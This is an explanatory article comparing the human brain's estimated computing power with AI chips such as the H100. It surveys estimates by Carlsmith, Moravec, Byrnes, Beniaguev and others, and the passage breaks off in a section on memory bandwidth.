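# Computing power available to AI compared with the human brain: the historical gap, when it closed, and whether hardware still limits human-level AI

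## What is being compared when a computer is set beside a brain?

The human brain is the only physical system known to have human-level intelligence, and AI researchers have long used it as a yardstick for their machines. They reason that a computer that can do as much computation as a brain might be able to do the same work. For most of the field's history, computers fell far short. By the most widely used estimates, a single AI data-centre chip now does about as much arithmetic as one brain.

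Forecasters such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil based predictions about AI on the date when affordable computers would match the brain's computing power. The meaning of that date depends on what one counts in the brain and in the computer, and the two have few parts in common.

### The brain in numbers

An adult human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and roughly as many cells of other kinds. A neuron collects signals through branches called dendrites. When the voltage across its outer membrane crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre called the axon to its synapses, the points where it meets other neurons. There, the spike can release chemicals that slightly raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. Neuroscientists often summarise the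 size of this effect as a single number, the synapse's weight. Weights change with experience, which is part of how a brain learns.

In his 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that the human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* gives about 7,000 synapses per cortical neuron and 1.5 × 10^14 in total, near the bottom of that range.

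Estimates of how often neurons fire vary widely. Carlsmith thinks that an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives averages of 1.5 to 4 spikes a second, probably from recordings in animals, and several older estimates of the brain's computing power used assumed rates of 10 or 100. Multiplying Carlsmith's rates by his synapse counts gives between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second. Most estimates of the brain's computing power start from a product of this kind, so a tenfold error in the firing rate causes a tenfold error in the estimate.

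All this activity takes about 20 watts, though *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives a range of 15 to 25. That is little power for a computer, but the brain uses up to 20% of the body's energy at rest while making up only about 2% of its weight. Even basic figures like these deserve some caution, since neuroscientists long accepted that the brain had ten glia, its supporting cells, for every neuron, until better counts brought the ratio down to about one.

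### The computer in numbers

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, as a string of significant digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. A machine's speed in FLOP/s is the number of these operations it performs per second. A figure in FLOP, without the "/s", is a total number of operations, regardless of how long they take.

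A computer stores each number in a fixed count of bits, called its precision, and arithmetic on fewer bits is faster but less exact. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits. Neural networks, the programs behind present-day AI, work with much coarser numbers, so designers of AI chips have focused on 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. The H100, a data-centre chip that NVIDIA began shipping in late 2022, does at most 67 trillion FLOP/s on 64-bit numbers, about 990 trillion on 16-bit numbers and about 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The choice of precision can therefore change the result of a comparison between this chip and a brain by a factor of about thirty.

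NVIDIA's table lists 16-bit and 8-bit speeds twice as high as those given here, because NVIDIA assumes that two in every four stored numbers are zero and that the chip can skip them. Figures for ordinary, or "dense", arithmetic are safer to compare. Spheron, a company that rents out H100s, lists 989 trillion operations per second for dense 16-bit arithmetic.

Dense or not, these are peak speeds, which a chip reaches only if its arithmetic units never wait for data, and they often do. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes of memory and can move 3.35 trillion bytes a second between that memory and its arithmetic units, a rate called its memory bandwidth. Dividing the 16-bit peak by the bandwidth shows that the chip must perform nearly 300 operations on each byte it fetches to stay fully busy. A program that performs fewer will run below the peak, however fast the arithmetic is. As Carlsmith understands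 it, FLOP/s is often not the bottleneck in AI or in brain modelling. His estimates assume that memory and communication are always adequate, and he is clear that the estimates alone can't show which actual machine would match a person.

AI companies use many kinds of chip, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by that of an H100. Google's TPU v3, an older AI chip, is listed at 1.23 × 10^14 operations a second and counts as 0.062 of an H100, which puts the H100 at 1.98 × 10^15. An H100 runs half as fast at 16 bits, which gives the convenient rule that one H100-equivalent is about 10^15 FLOP/s. The unit leaves out memory and counts idle chips in full.

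### What "the brain's FLOP/s" could mean

The number of "operations" a brain performs depends on which events one counts. There are far more openings and closings of ion channels (the pores that let charge through a cell's membrane) than spikes arriving at synapses. Some of what happens at a synapse may amount to an addition, but much of what neurons do has no obvious counterpart in arithmetic. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* estimates that the brain's synapses perform the rough equivalent of at least 10^17 FLOP/s "according to one definition", but cautions against taking the analogy with digital computers literally.

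Carlsmith explains the difficulty with a bridge. Suppose a town has one bridge, made of steel, and somebody asks how many bricks it is equal to. The question has no answer until the person says what the number is for, because the comparison could be of weight, strength or price. Somebody who wants to build a second bridge out of bricks can instead ask how many would be *enough* to cross the same river, and studying the steel bridge closely may help answer that. If the answer is 100,000, then that many bricks will do, but a cleverer design might need far fewer, and studying the steel bridge won't reveal how many.

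Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer, running the right program, to do any cognitive task a human brain can do. His best guess, with wide margins, is around 10^15. He defines a task as a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a hard software problem and producing working code within an hour, or reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and writing a competent review within a week. He does not ask whether the machine would be conscious or would do the task the way a person does.

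Simulating the brain's biology is a different task and can take vastly more computing power, depending on how much biological detail is included. Carlsmith cites estimates from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 study of brain emulation that range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of populations of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. He illustrates the difference with the video game *Donkey Kong*, which people played on an old microprocessor, the MOS 6502. A programmer today could rewrite the game for another machine, imitate the 6502's logic gates, or model every one of its transistors. The game on the screen would be the same each time, but the computing power required would differ enormously. A simulation figure can therefore greatly overstate what a system achieves. Modelling a modern AI chip transistor by transistor, for example, would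 take many more operations than the chip itself performs.

Another quantity is the least computing power that *any* method would need to do what the brain does. This depends on the best possible algorithms, which nobody knows, so the brain is only indirect evidence about it. One reason to expect the minimum to be well below what the brain uses is that evolution worked under constraints that engineers don't face. It had to grow the brain from a small genome, feed it and fit it into a skull, and it could never restart the design from scratch. But the AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to perform at least some tasks in close to the most efficient way, using most of its resources. If he is right, a machine that must match people at *everything* cannot use much less computing power than a brain does. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim, and it seems hard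 to test.

Many published estimates don't specify which of these quantities they refer to, which can lead readers to two mistakes. Readers may treat the computing power needed for a detailed simulation as a requirement for matching the brain's abilities, and wrongly conclude that computers are hopelessly far behind. They may also mistake a sufficient amount for the minimum, and wrongly conclude that any system running on less cannot be as capable as a person.

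### Running a system and training it

A FLOP/s figure for the brain bears on how fast finished AI software must compute to keep up with a person when it is *running*. The software must first be produced, which in machine learning happens through training. The network runs on a very large number of examples or trials, and after each batch a procedure slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its performance.

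Training a network takes far more computation than using it once. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, a network that sorts photographs into categories. It needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture, and its training took about 10^19, a billion times as much. On a machine that sustained 10^15 FLOP/s, classifying the picture would take a hundred-thousandth of a second and training would take nearly three hours. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go, played about five million games against itself during training.

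A developer can therefore have plenty of hardware to run a system but far too little to train it. Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts emphasised hardware equivalent to a working brain, although both men recognised that software was a separate problem and also made arguments about it. The natural human counterpart of training is the learning a person does while growing up. The brain's total computation over those years should therefore be compared with the total computation used to train the system.

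A network that takes more arithmetic to run will, other things equal, take more to train, since training consists largely of running the network over and over. This is why Open Philanthropy wanted an estimate for the brain. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra was using such figures to work out when developers could afford to *train* various kinds of AI system.

### Three thresholds

Even if everyone agreed on 10^15 FLOP/s as the figure for the brain, people would still mean different things by saying that computers had reached the brain's level.

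They might mean that a machine of that power exists somewhere. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and had cost about a billion dollars. By this standard, computers had comfortably passed the brain's level, but a single machine at that price is of little use to a researcher who wants to try out an idea. A related condition is that large AI projects can afford to use as much computing power as a brain. Grace (2015) raised the possibility that human-level AI would follow as soon as this condition was met, if the brain's algorithms turn out to be easy.

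Or they might mean that the machine performs as many computations as a brain at no greater cost than running a brain, which is how the research group AI Impacts defines "human-level hardware". Its *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) puts human earnings at very roughly $100 an hour. A computer lasts about three years, so a buyer who paid that rate around the clock could spend $2.6 million on one. This is a rather generous limit. At $10 an hour, still more than many people in the world earn, it falls to $260,000. This threshold is the relevant one for questions about jobs and wages, because a machine that does a person's work at a thousand times the price would replace very few people.

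The third possibility is that AI developers can use that much computing routinely, for months at a time and on experiments that may well fail. This depends less on the price of one machine than on how many machines there are and who has access to them. For example, You and colleagues estimate that two data-centre campuses in Indiana and Mississippi held about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips for the AI developer Anthropic in January 2026. Each chip counts as two thirds of an H100, so together they equal nearly 870,000 H100s.

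These events can be years apart, and a claim about when hardware "caught up" is hard to check unless it includes both the threshold and the estimate of the brain's computing power.

### Hardware does not supply the software

Reaching any of the three thresholds is not enough for human-level AI, which also needs suitable software. AI Impacts argues that human-level hardware gives human-level AI if the software uses it as efficiently as a brain would. Human-level AI could arrive before the hardware threshold if the software is more efficient than that, and would arrive after it if the software is less efficient and needs more powerful machines.

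The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of the connections between them since 1986. Carlsmith's high estimate for modelling when one neuron fires is a million FLOP/s. At that rate, the worm's neurons would need about 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s in total, less than a millionth of the 16-bit peak of one H100. Yet as of 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Researchers seem to have lacked knowledge of what the cells do, which more chips would not have provided.

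Developers can also try to build AI without copying biology. Training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would know how to write by hand, so a developer with enough hardware can obtain some of the software this way. How much depends on which abilities each kind of training produces, and we can't determine that by counting synapses.

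## How much arithmetic would be enough to do what the brain does?

Nobody can measure the brain's computing power directly, so Carlsmith estimated it in several ways. He added up the arithmetic needed to model the brain's signalling, scaled up from small parts of the brain whose work computers can already do, and used the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit. The results range over many orders of magnitude, so the assumptions behind each one matter a great deal.

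### Adding up the signals

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method. It assumes that what happens inside a brain cell affects what a person can do only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. If so, a computer model that got all those signals right could ignore most of the chemistry inside the cells.

The basic signal is a spike arriving at a synapse. Carlsmith multiplies the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes reach them, and then by the arithmetic that each arrival calls for:

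10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

His firing rates are lower than those in many older estimates because the brain's energy supply limits how often neurons can spike. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has enough energy for an average of only about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. Even with assumptions that all understated the energy spikes use, he got only 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Recordings from living animals often show higher rates, but electrodes may miss the less active neurons. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly ever fire.

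The arithmetic per spike is harder to estimate. The simplest answer is one FLOP, which adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Artificial neural networks use two operations per connection because they multiply the weight by the strength of the incoming signal before adding it, but a spike either arrives or doesn't, so no multiplication is needed. One study that Carlsmith cites suggests that a synapse's strength holds at least 4.7 bits of information, and others suggest fewer, so he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough.

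Real synapses are more complicated than this. The ion channels that a spike opens take time to close, so its effect on the receiving neuron rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated in 2010 that reproducing this curve would take 40 FLOP per spike. Synapses are also unreliable, and often release no chemical when a spike arrives. Carlsmith doubts that this adds much computation, since a computer can generate random numbers easily, though the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him it was an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in some complicated way. Carlsmith chose the upper figure of 100 FLOP, a round number that nobody has measured, to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 and leave a safety margin for whatever else is missing.

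Many earlier writers also multiplied the number of synapses by a firing rate. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 spikes a second and got 10^16 operations a second. Ten years later Kurzweil multiplied 10^14 connections by 200 calculations a second and got 2 × 10^16. Estimates of this kind run from about 10^12 to 10^17, and Carlsmith traces most of the spread to different synapse counts and firing rates. Their rough agreement doesn't confirm them, because they all rely on counting spikes at synapses and would all be wrong if that approach is wrong.

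### Firing decisions and learning

A brain model also has to work out when each neuron fires. This can take as much arithmetic as the synapses do, even though the brain has at least a thousand times more synapses than neurons. In Carlsmith's count, a synapse needs arithmetic only when a spike arrives, which happens once a second or less, while the model may have to calculate a thousand times a second whether each neuron should fire.

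How much arithmetic each check takes depends on the model of the neuron. The simplest, borrowed from artificial networks, adds up the inputs and passes on the total if it is positive. At one FLOP per neuron every ten milliseconds, it would need 10^13 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons, Carlsmith's round figure. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real cells, takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model, which uses equations for the currents of different ions through the cell's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith thinks this last model is more than is needed and uses it as his upper figure.

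One reason to think so is that simpler models already predict the firing of some real neurons fairly well. In work by Wulfram Gerstner and Richard Naud that Carlsmith cites, a model with a firing threshold predicted about 90% of the spiking of a cell in a living animal's visual pathway. For cells in a dish, a similar model predicted about 82% of the spikes in one type of neuron and 60% in another. In many such tests, the experimenter injects current directly into the cell body, which bypasses any processing the dendrites would have done on a natural input.

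A score of 60% or 90% is also hard to interpret. Someone who knew the statistics of English speech could predict a lot about a conversation, such as its common sounds and when the speakers take turns, without being able to produce a sensible sentence. Similarly, a neuron model could predict many spikes correctly but get the important ones wrong. Outside the senses and muscle control, neuroscientists mostly don't know what task a given circuit performs, so they can't check whether this is happening.

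A computer would also have to calculate how learning changes the weights of synapses. Nobody knows what rule the brain follows. Under the simplest candidates, called Hebbian rules, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the two neurons it joins, and each update takes perhaps three to five FLOP. Gradient descent, the method AI developers use to train neural networks, takes roughly as much arithmetic again as running the network. Carlsmith rightly calls it naive to estimate the arithmetic from the brain's energy use, because a process that uses very little energy can still take a lot of arithmetic to simulate. If the two were proportional, learning would at most double the total, since by Lennie's figures more than half of the cortex's energy goes on ordinary signalling.

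He settles on 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning as well, and considers this estimate one of the method's largest uncertainties. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told him that the brain may be tuning its ion channels as well as its synapses. There are far more channels than synapses, so learning could require much more computation.

The estimates for synapses, firing and learning add up to about 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith rounds this to 10^13 to 10^17, because the inputs are too rough to justify more precision.

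Carlsmith's estimate includes no extra computation for the brain's other ways of signalling. Some of these are slow. A neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release a single packet of the larger molecules called neuropeptides. Others involve glia, which take part in some processing, but one study put the energy use of a non-neuronal cell at about 3% of a neuron's. Electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells, are harder to leave out. A model may need to update them at every time-step, so they would add little computation only if they were about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses. Carlsmith omits them mostly because neuroscientists treat them as minor, and he admits that this emphasis may partly reflect what their instruments can detect.

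### Choices that move the total

Counting a synapse's computation only when a spike arrives greatly lowers the estimate. If the model had to update every synapse every millisecond, even one FLOP per update would total 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, at or above the top of Carlsmith's range. Some brain simulations work this way, but others don't. A large cortical simulation in 2009, for example, updated its neurons at every step but its synapses only when something happened to them. So the approach that needs less computation is feasible, at least if silent synapses do nothing that matters.

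A neuron's dendrites raise a similar problem. In the simple picture, they are wires that carry signals to the cell body, but they can produce their own spikes and combine inputs in ways that go beyond addition. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic and was then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested to Carlsmith that the branching shape of dendrites limits how much computation this can add. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them takes 1,000 FLOP, and a generous allowance of 10 FLOP for the final firing rule brings the total to 1,010. If the inputs instead arrive on ten branches, each of which adds up its own 100 inputs and applies its own rule before passing the result on, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. A tree can't have more branching points than inputs, so in this example even the most elaborate neuron would need about eleven times as much computation as the simple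 one.

This is a neat argument, but it depends on the model already doing computation for every input at every step. If synapses need computation only when a spike arrives, while hundreds of branches have to run their rules every millisecond, the branches account for most of the computation and the total can grow by a factor of 100 or 1,000. Carlsmith points this out himself, but notes that models of dendrites usually have fewer branches than that, and that a program might not need to run the rules at every step.

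A test of the mechanistic method on a computer chip suggests that the count is too high. Carlsmith applied the method to a V100 as if he didn't know how the chip worked. The V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock cycles per second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip can actually do only about 10^14. The method overestimates by a factor of 200,000 because no single transistor does anything as useful as a FLOP.

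Doing what the brain does may take much less arithmetic than simulating every neuron. One study suggests that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons, perhaps because single neurons are so unreliable that the brain uses many of them to represent one quantity. Digital hardware is more reliable, so a computer might need to track only the ten variables. Carlsmith writes that with more time he would have looked into this before anything else. That seems the right priority, because if the finding held across the brain, it could lower the estimate more than any refinement of the synapse count.

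### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

Carlsmith's functional method starts with the amount of computing a computer needs to do a job that it can already do as well as a piece of the brain, then scales that amount up to the whole brain. This avoids the question of which parts to count.

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres carry the retina's output to the rest of the brain, and each reports on edges or movement in one patch of the image. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in a similar picture, so the retina's million detections would take 100 million instructions. The retina handles about ten such images a second, which brings the total to a billion instructions a second,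 or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). A human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as a retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second, and based his forecasts on that figure.

The scaling is the shakiest step. Moravec scales by volume, but he also says that the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by neuron count, a ratio of only 1,000, would give 10^12 instructions a second. Merkle made a similar calculation from the retina and got between 10^12 and 10^14. The method assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful work, per neuron or per cubic centimetre, as the retina, where signals flow almost entirely in one direction.

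Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS allows 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumed very efficient programs that do the work of a thousand neurons at once without imitating any of them.

Later models of the retina need far more computation. In 2019, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network to predict how cells in a salamander's retina respond to natural images. Its predictions correlated with the real responses at more than 0.7, when the cells' reliability was only about 0.8. Carlsmith estimates that deep networks of this kind, including some that model neurons elsewhere in the brain, use roughly 10^7 to 10^10 FLOP/s per cell. Even at 10^7, the retina's million output cells would need 10^13 FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the retina. Multiplying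 that by his factor of 100,000 gives 10^18 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

That multiplication probably overstates the computation needed, since one network can share most of its work among many cells. Models that use less computation also do well in some experiments. The neuroscientist Markus Meister reported that a simple model's predictions had a correlation of 80% with real retinal responses to a film. When the same film was shown repeatedly to the same cells, their responses had a correlation of 85 to 90%. Carlsmith treats the networks that use more computation as very weak evidence for a higher figure.

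Another candidate is the visual cortex, which does much of the brain's visual processing. Networks trained to recognise objects develop internal activity that resembles activity in the brain, so such a network can stand in for the matching tissue. ResNet-152, for example, needs about 10^10 FLOP per picture, or 10^11 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. If it did the job of a hundredth of the brain, the whole brain would need 10^13 FLOP/s, and if it did the job of a thousandth, 10^14. Nobody knows the right fraction, or everything the visual cortex does besides recognising objects. Carlsmith takes estimates of this kind as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s isn't much too low.

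In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler made a broader comparison between the computing needs of AI systems that recognise images, transcribe speech and translate text and the share of the brain that might do similar work. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's capacity. His conclusion depends on the same guesswork about how much of the brain does each task. It also assumes that the abilities AI had in 2019 were typical of the ones it lacked.

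### The ceiling set by energy

Physics limits how much any system can compute on a given supply of energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, equal to the temperature multiplied by Boltzmann's constant and by the natural logarithm of 2. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this works out as follows:

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit

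At Landauer's minimum of about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, a brain running on 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives a limit of 3.48 × 10^20 bit operations per joule at 300 kelvin, slightly below body temperature, which yields the same figure for 20 watts. Sandberg (2016) published a higher ceiling of about 1.6 × 10^22 bits a second, but he used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, less than half of what Landauer's formula gives.

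The brain almost certainly does far less than this ceiling, because reaching it would mean spending all its energy on erasing bits at perfect efficiency, leaving none for keeping cells alive or sending signals along axons. A 1998 study found that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times as much energy as the thermodynamic minimum. If the whole brain were that inefficient, it would handle roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits a second.

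The ceiling of 7 × 10^21 is in bit erasures per second, and the ceiling in FLOP/s must be well below that. A FLOP is a long chain of simpler logical steps, and Sharma notes that each FLOP changes many bits. If each FLOP took 1,000 erasures, the ceiling would be 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

The ceiling could be too low for two reasons. Landauer's minimum applies only to steps that destroy information, so a machine that never discarded any could in principle use less energy than this, though it would be surprising if warm, noisy cells worked that way. A digital computer might also need many steps to reproduce something that the brain's chemistry does in one. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, but he thinks it unlikely that a computer would need more FLOP/s than the ceiling. Some of the experts he spoke to were quite confident that it wouldn't.

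### Carlsmith's verdict

Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. Under these estimates, the chance that 10^15 is too little could still be nearly one half.

He is a philosopher and relied heavily on other people's judgement. He consulted more than 30 experts, whom he found through other experts' recommendations and his own and his colleagues' connections, and he made no rigorous attempt to find a representative sample. He thinks this may have favoured people sympathetic to low figures. Many of the experts told him that views on the subject, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling, the tradition people trained in, or wanting their own research to be important.

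Estimates depend largely on where people place the burden of proof. Some neuroscientists start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out. Most of the experiments that would settle the matter don't exist, so both groups can keep their starting assumptions. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants favoured levels of detail that would need between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. However, they were considering how to copy a brain, which is harder than matching its abilities, and they were not a random sample.

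The range hasn't narrowed much since. In 2026, Sharma found published estimates from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, depending on which events in the brain people count. He uses 10^16 as a central value and warns that it could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

### The case that less is enough

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound on what human-level AI requires. He gives a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC from 2023 would be enough. The graphics card he has in mind, Nvidia's RTX 4090, does about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

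Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes. He thinks its upper end is too cautious and narrows the range to between 10^13 and 10^14 spikes a second, which at one operation per spike brings the total down to at most 10^14 operations a second. He then argues that a sensible program would need even fewer, because it wouldn't simulate each neuron individually. The cortex groups its neurons into small columns of about a hundred, and Byrnes guesses that a programmer could write one piece of code for whatever a column does. If the brain represents an idea by activating a few random neurons from a large pool, a program could give each idea a serial number instead. A chip can also use methods that take many steps in a row, which the brain can't do because neurons are too slow.

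Most of this seems reasonable, and it fits Carlsmith's V100 example and the finding about ten variables. But it assumes that the column's function can be described compactly, and nobody has written such a description. If the details of individual neurons matter, the reduction in computation disappears.

Another difficulty is that the graphics card reaches its quoted speed only when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers, whereas spikes are scattered thinly over a huge number of synapses. A program that ran the brain's connections as full grids, updating every synapse a hundred times a second whether or not a spike arrived, would need 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith regards this waste as an engineering problem that better chips could solve. He may well be right, but Byrnes's claim is about a card that was already on sale. The claim therefore depends on finding a program that suits that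 card, and on his separate argument that it would fit in the card's memory.

### The case that much more is needed

The best-known evidence for a high figure comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who tested how large an artificial network has to be to imitate a single neuron of the cortex (first released in 2019, published in 2021). They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron, and trained networks to predict its voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. The network that succeeded had seven layers of 128 channels each and accounted for about 95% of the variation in the cell's voltage.

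Running that network takes around 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond of the neuron's activity. Carlsmith calculates that this is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times his best guess for the brain.

The team traced the difficulty to one type of receptor, called NMDA. When they removed its effect, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. NMDA receptors respond to voltage as well as to chemicals, and they act over a relatively long time, so the effect of one input depends on what else has recently arrived nearby.

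Getting from this result to a figure for the whole brain takes several more assumptions, and some of them look doubtful:

- *The network is about as small as it can be.* Beniaguev and colleagues say themselves that their figure is an upper bound and that a much smaller network may exist.
- *The brain depends on exact voltages and the timing of every spike.* If the rate of firing is what matters in most places, a rougher imitation would do. Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues matched a different detailed model of a pyramidal cell in 2003 with a network of just two layers, which explained 94% of the variance.
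- *Every neuron is as complicated as this one.* About 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small granule cells with comparatively few synapses.
- *The effort of imitating a thing measures what it can do.* Carlsmith points out that it may take a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, and nobody would use a hurricane as a supercomputer.

Landauer's limit is another reason to doubt the figure of 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. At that rate, a brain running on 20 watts could erase only three or four bits per FLOP. Ordinary digital arithmetic needs far more, so the brain is very unlikely to be doing the equivalent of that much arithmetic. Much of the network's computation probably goes into translating a biological process into a form poorly suited to that process.

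Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a good test, which is to teach a living neuron a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that one neuron could do it. Success would be strong evidence that simple neuron models leave out something important. Until someone tries, the Beniaguev result shows that a neuron can be hard to predict but gives little evidence about whether the brain uses that complexity.

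Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, propose that the brain's basic unit is a ball of connected neurons, a "neural sphere", and that it stores information in repeating patterns of electrical activity. From this theory they calculate that a human brain can do 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is several thousand times Carlsmith's best guess but less than a hundredth of the total from the single-neuron networks.

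The theory grew out of simulations of very small groups of neurons. In the most thorough one, Ma and Guo ran a sphere of five neurons from more than 220,000 starting conditions and found that nearly all the runs settled into a repeating pattern. Different starting conditions often led to different patterns, so they think such a group could store a great deal. Their simulated neurons receive no input from outside the group.

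In three of the four ten-neuron spheres that Ma and Guo describe, the neurons kept firing indefinitely, at around 340 spikes a second in one and at averages of 76 and 167 in the others. In the fourth, which had the sparsest connections, they fired a few times and went quiet. Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would already use more energy than the whole brain receives. A few small groups of neurons could fire at the higher rates for a short time, but anyone who proposes that such activity carries the brain's memories needs to explain where the energy comes from.

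Ma and Guo use Landauer's principle to calculate that a brain of this capacity would be up to 79% efficient, and they take this as support for their theory. But this shows only that their estimate doesn't exceed a physical limit, which is also true of every lower estimate. An efficiency of 79% is also hard to reconcile with the finding that synapses and cells use at least 100,000 times the minimum energy. The estimate is best read as the capacity the brain would have if their theory of memory were true, and there is still little evidence for that theory.

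### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, mechanistic | Counts spikes at synapses and allows for firing and learning | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | Synapses cost nothing between spikes, and neurons may be the wrong level of detail |
| Moravec | Scales up from robot vision programs that do the retina's job | 10^14 instructions per second | Scaling by neurons instead of volume gives 10^12 |
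| Drexler | Compares AI systems for images, speech and translation with parts of the brain | 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough | Nobody knows which share of the brain each system matches |
| Deep networks of retinal cells | Multiplies the cost per cell, then scales up by volume | 10^18 FLOP/s or more | Ignores work that one network can share among many cells |
| Landauer limit | Divides the brain's power by the least energy needed to erase a bit | At most 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second | A ceiling in bits, probably far above what the brain does |
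| Carlsmith, overall | Weighs the methods and expert opinion | 10^15 FLOP/s more likely than not enough; under 10% that more than 10^21 is needed | The choice of experts may favour low figures |
| Sharma | Takes a central value from published estimates | 10^16 FLOP/s, give or take a factor of ten | The published estimates share many of their assumptions |
| Byrnes | Counts spikes and assumes that software can simplify groups of neurons | 10^14 FLOP/s is ample | Nobody has written the software |
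| Beniaguev and colleagues, scaled up by Carlsmith | Measures the network needed to imitate one cortical neuron | 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s | Treats an upper bound for one cell as the requirement for every cell |
| Ma and Guo | Calculates capacity from a theory of "neural spheres" | 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s | Rests on tiny simulated groups that fire at rates the whole brain could not sustain |

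## Do memory and communication set a harder requirement than arithmetic?

Carlsmith's estimates leave out memory and communication. A computer keeps most of its data in memory chips beside the processor or in other machines, and fetching the data often takes longer than computing with it. A chip that matches a brain in arithmetic could still have too little memory to store what a brain stores, or move data too slowly.

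### Why a fast chip can sit idle

When a neural network answers one person's question, the chip has to fetch every weight it uses for each piece of text it produces, and it does two operations with each weight. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the chip does one operation per byte fetched. An H100 needs nearly 300 operations per byte to reach its peak speed, so here it runs at only about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a third of one percent of that peak.

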